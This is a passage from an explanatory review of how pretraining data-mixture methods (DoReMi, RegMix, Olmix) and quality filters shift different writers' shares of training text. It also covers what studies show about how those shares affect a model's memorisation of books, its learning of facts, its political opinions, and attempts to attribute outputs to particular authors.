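A search for the best predictions of web pages unsurprisingly gives web pages most of the weight. People discussing the Ubuntu operating system in a chat room get four times the weight of Wikipedia's editors, which is more surprising. Two of the methods greatly increase web writers' share of the mixture and the third reduces it, so readers can't infer from the word "optimised" whether a particular group gains or loses.

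Liu and colleagues also trained a model on Common Crawl pages alone, which gave writers in the other 16 sources no share. Its average score was 46.8, the same as with DoReMi's weights. The tests were mostly of common sense, reading and simple science, so this result is only weak evidence that the other writers were dispensable. The models were too small to do better than chance on MMLU or to solve many school mathematics problems, so Liu and colleagues left those tests out when they searched for the best loss to minimise. Academic writers were at a disadvantage because the models couldn't yet pass the tests on which academic writing might have helped.

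### The method behind Olmo 3's weights

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that set the topic weights for Olmo 3. They train models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using about three runs per domain, or 75 runs for 24 topics. For each of 52 tests, they fit the formula

predicted loss on test i = c_i + exp(Σ A_ik × w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of domain k, and A_ik is a fitted number that is lower the more that domain's text helps on test i. The loss is measured on the correct answer. The tests cover mathematics, code and common-sense questions, so a domain can gain weight only if its text helps with at least one of these.

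The software then looks for the weights with the lowest average predicted loss, subject to a limit on repetition:

w_k × B / N_k ≤ maximum number of passes

The left-hand side is the formula for exposure from the first section. Besides preventing overfitting, the limit on passes affects how much weight each topic receives. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit from two passes to five and then removed it, the weight of software development rose at each step and the weight of literature fell. They conclude that literature had received much of its weight because there wasn't enough of the more useful text. People who write about novels would therefore have had a smaller share if programmers had written more web pages.

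The software also penalises weights that move away from volume shares. Weights chosen without the penalty had the best predicted results, but models with 1 billion parameters did better when the penalty was applied. The predictions contain errors, and an unrestrained search tends to exploit them. The penalty limits this by keeping the weights closer to volume shares, so large topics keep some weight that the test results don't justify.

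Developers may also go on using weights after the corpus has changed. They keep adding and revising sources, and a new search each time takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues propose freezing the ratios among unchanged domains. If three domains have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new domain is given 60%, the old ones get 10%, 10% and 20%. In a simulation of five updates, ending with 64 domains, freezing the ratios brought an 11.6% improvement over weighting by volume, compared with 12.2% for a new search each time, and needed 74% fewer small runs. That is a good trade-off for a developer, but the ratio between religious and sports writers may then have been set before half of the domains were added.

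### How benchmarks decide which writing is wanted

Knowing only that a page came from the open web, a reader can infer little about what kind of text it is. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to label a sample of web pages by topic and format, then trained small classifiers to imitate the labels. They used the classifiers to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as personal blogs, news articles and tutorials.

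They adapted RegMix to search for the best weights for two tests. MMLU has exam questions on many academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that would plausibly come next in a description of an everyday situation. The table shows the weights the search found for each test, and the result of optimising for both at once.

| Topic or format | Share of corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
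|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| *Format:* academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
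| *Format:* tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| *Format:* news articles | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| *Format:* user reviews | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The choice between the two tests changes sports writers' share by a factor of roughly 100 and science writers' share by a factor of 11. People who write about literature lose about two thirds of their share with either test, and reviewers of products and restaurants lose share when MMLU is a target. Other tests would favour other people, but of the additional tests that Wettig and colleagues tried, only Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, led to a mixture with much more text about entertainment.

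The choice of labels affects which sources gain weight. This scheme counts recipes as tutorials, so people who write recipes benefit from the extra weight given to tutorials. If recipes had been a separate format, they might have gained less or more.

Topic and format weights multiply when developers use both. Wettig and colleagues selected 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so without weighting a page would have a 14.5% chance of selection. If topic and format are independent, which is roughly true of this corpus, the weights for both tests would give a blog post about science a 78% chance and a news report about sport a 3% chance.

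The combined mixture raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. Weighting by topic alone raised the average to 53.7% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.2%, although HellaSwag was one of its two targets. Wettig and colleagues conclude that the "quality" of data depends on the tests a developer chooses. For example, a careful match report is high-quality text for raising HellaSwag scores but low-quality text for raising MMLU scores.

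### How quality filters change the topics

A quality filter scores pages one at a time, but it also changes the share of each topic without anyone having to set topic weights. Wettig and colleagues measured these shares after selecting the highest-scoring pages with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, described in earlier sections.

| Topic | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
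|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter quadruples the share of history writers and cuts that of entertainment writers by 80%. DCLM's filter barely changes the share of entertainment writers and favours politics writers. Both filters raise the share of religious writers, but the mixture optimised for MMLU and HellaSwag lowers it to 3.2%.

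Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the filters' success came from these shifts by copying each filter's topic and format shares but picking pages at random within each group. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement in average test scores, so most of its benefit came from favouring certain topics and formats rather than from choosing better pages within them. The same method reproduced 35% of DCLM's improvement, so that filter depends much more on differences between individual pages.

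Test scores rose, but the models became worse at predicting held-out text. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus, 14.0 with DCLM's filter and 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's. DoReMi had the opposite result, as the domains that lost weight became easier to predict. When developers select data for benchmarks, the model can answer more exam questions but predict text less well from writers whose pages it seldom processed.

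### Do mixtures found with small models suit large ones?

All these methods except online mixing assume that a mixture that works for a small model will also work for a large one. The evidence is encouraging for models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used their 1-million-parameter models to predict how 64 mixtures would rank when used to train 1-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

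In 2026, Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test and got a correlation of only 0.73 with models of 1 million parameters, but about 0.9 with models of 15 million or more. They found from RegMix's public code that its "1-million" models had closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain the difference.

A high correlation across random mixtures mainly shows that small models can be used to tell good mixtures from bad ones. It is weaker evidence of how the best few rank, and authors' shares can differ greatly among those, as they did between DoReMi's two proxies. Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their mixtures transfer to other model sizes.

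Repetition is a more specific reason for doubt, because the same weight means more passes in a longer run. At a weight of 3%, a test run of 3 billion tokens processes less than 2% of the invented encyclopedia, while a run of 6,000 billion tokens makes 36 passes over it. The small run therefore measures the value of fresh text, even though most of the encyclopedia text in the large run is repeated.

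Olmix deals with this by limiting the number of passes over each source. With a maximum of four, the encyclopedia's weight can't exceed 2% in a run of 1,000 billion tokens or 0.33% in a run of 6,000 billion, however useful it was in the small-model tests. The limit and the length of the run therefore set the authors' share for a small source that the tests favour. Similarly, in the German experiments described in the section on repetition, a developer who had copied the smallest model's mixture for the largest would have given German writers five times the best weight.

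## Tests on trained models: whether more weight gives an author more say

Researchers have to test a trained model to learn how an author's share of the training text affects its output. They have looked for effects on the wording the model can repeat, the facts it can state correctly and the opinions it gives. The evidence is strongest for wording and weakest for opinions.

### Wording and the number of copies

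In most studies, a model counts as having memorised a passage if, given the opening, it continues with the exact words that follow in the training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this for GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on The Pile. They grouped passages by how often each appeared in the corpus, from 2 to about 900 times, and sampled 1,000 from each group. They then gave the models each passage without its last 50 tokens.

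The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An author with 200 copies would need another 200 to gain as much as an author with 2 copies gains from another 2. As a check, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes depended on its having been trained on the passage.

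In a study from the same year, Kandpal and colleagues counted how often models regenerate training text without being given its opening words. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites this study as evidence that duplication has a large effect on memorisation, but adds that models also memorise some text with few or no copies.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of the number of copies from that of how easy the text is to memorise. One of the other models that Carlini and colleagues tested memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

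Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Hubble* by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, encyclopedia articles, invented biographies and other texts into a training corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and an 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than a 1-billion-parameter model did.

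They also put the same insertions into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. Each text had equal exposure in both runs but only a fifth of the share in the longer one, and on nearly all the tests the longer run produced weaker memorisation. An author's share therefore seems to matter even when the number of passes stays the same. (The longer run also put more text between one copy and the next, which may be part of the reason.)

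*Hubble* also compares early and late text, a comparison missing from the published recipes. The final model had not memorised the inserted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. At least for exact wording, two authors with equal shares can therefore have very unequal influence, depending on when the model trained on their text.

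Deduplication reduces memorisation, except in the most heavily copied text. Carlini and colleagues tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4 with and without deduplication. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, deduplication cut the proportion memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above about 100 copies it made no difference, probably because the software misses some variants and a text with hundreds of copies has more variants to miss. Much of the text copied this often is boilerplate, but an author copied as widely would keep the advantage that deduplication takes away from moderately copied authors.

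### Which books a model can reproduce

Averages over a whole corpus hide large differences between authors. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

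Their method moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each position, it gives the model 50 tokens from the book and calculates the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 80% would fall far short of it. The table shows how much of each book Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised by this measure.

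| Book | Proportion memorised |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | about 96% |
| *1984* | nearly all |
| *The Alchemist* | 49% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *M. Butterfly* | almost none |
| *The Third Man* | almost none |

As with the last two books, the model had memorised little of most of the 200. It had also memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Across Books3, it had memorised about 0.6% of passages. Yet the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of all of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words.

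The mixture weight can't explain these differences, because developers set it for books as a group. J. K. Rowling's extra influence most plausibly came from further copies and quotations in other sources. *Beloved* supports this explanation, because the seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of the novel, and both contain lines that appear on many websites. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages were quotations from other people, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

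How much a model memorises also depends on its developer's choices. Two models of similar size to Llama 3.1 70B, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorised 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 49% for Llama. The companies haven't published how often each model was trained on the book, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from repetition and how much from other differences in training.

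In a follow-up, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined how improbable a passage can be and still count as memorised. They paired four books with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1 was trained. They first removed quotations of older texts from the newer books, such as lines from a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. The model can't have memorised the remaining prose, so the highest probability it gives to any passage there shows how well it can guess that author's writing. Any passage of the older book with a higher probability counts as memorised.

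By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of Coates's essays, just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%). In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed the test.

However, some passages that passed had a probability of about 1 in 10²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, generating one of them would probably take several times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Much of a novelist's wording can therefore leave a measurable trace in a model even if it has practically no chance of appearing in the model's answers.

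### What GPT-4 knew about novels

A model can learn a good deal about a book without being able to recite it. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and an earlier model behind ChatGPT on 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each with one character's name and no other names, then removed that name and asked the models to fill it in. Guessing "Mary" every time would have been right in 0.6% of cases. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and scored zero.

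GPT-4 filled in 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* and 57% in *1984*. The averages for groups of books were much lower:

| Books | Names GPT-4 filled in correctly |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
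| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

Cooper and colleagues (2026) list this test among those that use too little text to prove memorisation. Even for Wikipedia articles written after its training, another model they tested correctly predicted the next ten tokens about a quarter as often as it did for articles it had trained on. Small differences near the bottom of the table may therefore mean little. But luck can't produce a score of 76%, and a model that learned Harry's name from reviews has still learned something about the book, even if it never trained on the novel.

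To see why GPT-4 knew some books better than others, Chang and colleagues searched the web and two training corpora, C4 and The Pile, for ten-word phrases from each book. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of matches was 0.74 on Google, 0.71 in C4 and 0.84 in The Pile. For later books, mostly still in copyright, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.41. They suspect that a book's popularity raises both its score and its number of matches, since a widely read novel is quoted more online and may also appear several times in collections such as Books3.

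GPT-4's memorization of famous books also affected its answers about other books. When it got a name wrong, it was about four times as likely to give a name associated with the books it had memorized best as one associated with those it had memorized least (if the published log-odds of 1.37 use natural logarithms). This is one of the few direct signs that heavily represented authors influence what a model writes about other people's work.

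### Why deduplication leaves famous authors prominent

The phrases from copyrighted novels appeared on Goodreads, where readers post reviews and favourite quotations, and on study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. Chang and colleagues picked the passages at random, so they weren't only the famous lines. A teacher who assigns a novel may raise its author's share of the training text, because study sites then quote it.

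Deduplicating whole pages would miss nearly all of this. Suppose two 600-word reviews quote the same 60 words of a novel and share no other text. They have 56 of their 1,136 distinct five-word sequences in common, a similarity of 0.05. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that the software treats them as copies is about one in two billion. Software that deletes repeated passages of 50 tokens or more would catch this quotation, but not one of 30 words.

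*Hubble* offers some evidence on whether the quotations themselves matter. Wei and colleagues deleted documents that matched passages from popular and unpopular old books, then inserted the passages equally often. The smaller models memorised the wording of both kinds of book about equally well, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly better.

Models may learn facts better from rewordings than from exact reprints. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the invented biographies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings recalled details from a person's name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. Deduplication that matches wording removes reprints but leaves rewordings, so a novelist whom critics and students discuss in their own words would keep the more useful kind of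 repetition. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by deleting the quotations and discussion of some authors and retraining.

### When a small share teaches almost nothing

In the tests described so far, more text led to more memorisation or knowledge, though at a diminishing rate. For facts that appear rarely, the relationship can be much more abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, in wording that varied from one pass to the next.

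A model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens from a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies. When the biographies made up 30% of the text or less, the model recalled almost none of the facts in them. When they made up 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts. Longer training didn't help when the biographies made up too small a share. A smaller model, trained with biographies as 20% of its text, processed each one about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing from them.

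Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a store of limited capacity, M, and asking what reduces the overall loss most. If biographies have weight r and each fact has frequency p among them, then

gain from storing one more bit of facts = r × p

gain from storing one more bit of web text = (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

The second line assumes that the loss on web text falls as a power of capacity, with A and α fitted to experiments. If the second gain is larger, the best use of the next bit is web text, and the model stores no facts at all. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so they have capacity to spare for rarer facts. Setting the two gains equal shows that, when r is small,

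minimum frequency of a fact ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about a fourteenth as often. Open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba showed a similar pattern, with larger models able to answer questions about less popular Wikipedia topics.

Dividing a fixed weight equally among too many authors can leave every one of them below the threshold. At weights up to 30%, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of biographies, because each one was below the threshold. When Gu and colleagues deleted 44% of the biographies at random, accuracy over the full set reached 39.8%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. When they deleted only 37.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

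These percentages don't transfer to real sources. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of a recent open model, but that doesn't mean the model learned nothing from it. Encyclopedia articles vary in difficulty, and many of their facts also appear elsewhere. The threshold applies to each fact, so findings that appear only in a local historian's work are much more likely to fall below it than facts in a biography of Napoleon.

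The result also complicates the use of small proxy models to choose mixtures. A source can look worthless in a small model because its facts fall below that model's threshold for learning them, even if a larger model would.

### Whether training text changes a model's opinions

If the weighted-average formula holds for opinions, giving one political group more weight should move a model's answers towards that group. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued training copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2, each copy on either news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. The six sets of text were about the same size, and they had removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful.

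They then gave each model the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on social and economic scales, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled in a blank with words such as "agree" or "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response, and another program classified it as agreement or disagreement.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Most shifts were small, but in the largest one reported, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Equal amounts of text therefore didn't have equal influence, perhaps because people state their opinions more directly on Reddit than in news articles.

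The copies of each model differed only in the extra text, so this controlled experiment shows that the choice of source can change measured opinions. We can't infer from it how large a change to expect if a developer raises a domain's weight from 3% to 6% throughout pretraining, because the partisan text came at the end, with no other text mixed in. The order of training affects memorisation and may well affect opinions too.

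Feng and colleagues compared existing models and found that BERT and its relatives gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models. They suggest that older books in BERT's training text may be one reason. But these models also differ in design, size and later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the books.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measures the training text itself, classifying the political leaning of documents in open corpora. It then compares the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the answers of models trained on them. The study covers three model families with separate training corpora, which makes it less likely that one shared dataset explains the pattern. Its evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't change the text and retrain the models.

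### Does later training cancel the effect?

A sceptic could argue that a model's opinions come from the later training on instructions and human preferences, whatever the mixture weights were.

The formula for feedback training in the theory section shows when the sceptic would be right. Suppose feedback divides the odds of "yes" in the main street example by 100. The probability of "yes" then falls from the pretrained model's 50% to 1.0% with equal weights, and from 74% to 2.8% with group A upsampled, so the mixture hardly matters. If feedback leaves the odds unchanged, the gap of 24 percentage points remains. Later training should therefore override the mixture mainly on questions that developers deliberately address, and on others to which its effects happen to generalize.

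Tests for memorised text show that later training can change what users see without removing what the model has learned. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that chatbots tend not to produce memorised text under the standard tests, yet researchers have found large amounts of it in some deployed models. Further training can also make it reappear. Opinions may not behave the same way, but a change in a chatbot's answers doesn't prove that pretraining has lost its influence.

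Feng and colleagues have the most relevant controlled evidence on opinions. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions performed similarly overall but differed in how they classified hate speech against particular groups and false claims from particular sources. The same later training had not erased the effects of different earlier text. But detecting hate speech is a much narrower task than answering questions as a chatbot, and none of this training used human preferences.

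*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* adds that pretraining corpora contain 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the datasets used for later training, presumably as a share of each dataset. It also cites research suggesting that later training mostly refines what a model has already learned, unless developers try to change its values. But the amount of political text is a poor measure of its effect, because a few thousand judgements about how to answer political questions could matter more than millions of ordinary news articles.

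A better test would be to pretrain two models on the same sources with different weights, give both the same preference training, and ask them the same political questions before and after that training. Neither study of political opinions did this.

### Tracing an answer back to one author

All of these experiments concern groups of authors, or texts that researchers inserted on purpose. Attribution methods try to trace a model's output to particular training texts. In principle, the influence of author a on some answer is

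influence of a = average result when training includes a's text − average result when it doesn't

The averages cover many training runs because chance affects each one. Carlini and colleagues point out that definitions of this kind can require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical when the models are large.

Even with unlimited computing, the result depends on exactly what the researcher removes. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) scores each document by how much better models predict it when they have trained on it than when they haven't. Among frequently repeated documents, those with more near-duplicates had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.39, whereas repetition usually increases memorisation. If an essay is on 50 websites, removing one copy leaves 49, so each copy appears to have almost no influence. A fair test would remove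 every copy, and a stricter one would also remove the reviews that quote the essay.

Agreement between authors causes the same difficulty. If a thousand residents make the same argument about the main street, each resident's influence is close to zero by this measure, but the group's isn't. No experiment can determine how to divide the credit among them.

Practical methods estimate influence without retraining the model from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from a text the model has generated. The researchers adjust the model slightly to make that text more likely, and separately to make it less likely, and measure how the model's loss changes on each piece of training text. The pieces whose loss changes most are the most likely sources. The pieces can be any size,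 so a researcher could combine everything by one author. The method can trace style as well as facts. It did better than earlier methods on measures of influence, but Berdoz and colleagues still call the general task "a fundamental open problem".

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a newspaper seeking payment and a developer that doesn't want to pay would have reason to choose different methods.

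These methods need the training text, so they are of little use to an author who wants to know about a closed model. The author can still test whether the model reproduces long passages of their work, and a strong result would show that it has memorised those words from some source. A negative result would show very little, because models don't memorise all their training text and can't always reproduce what they have memorised.
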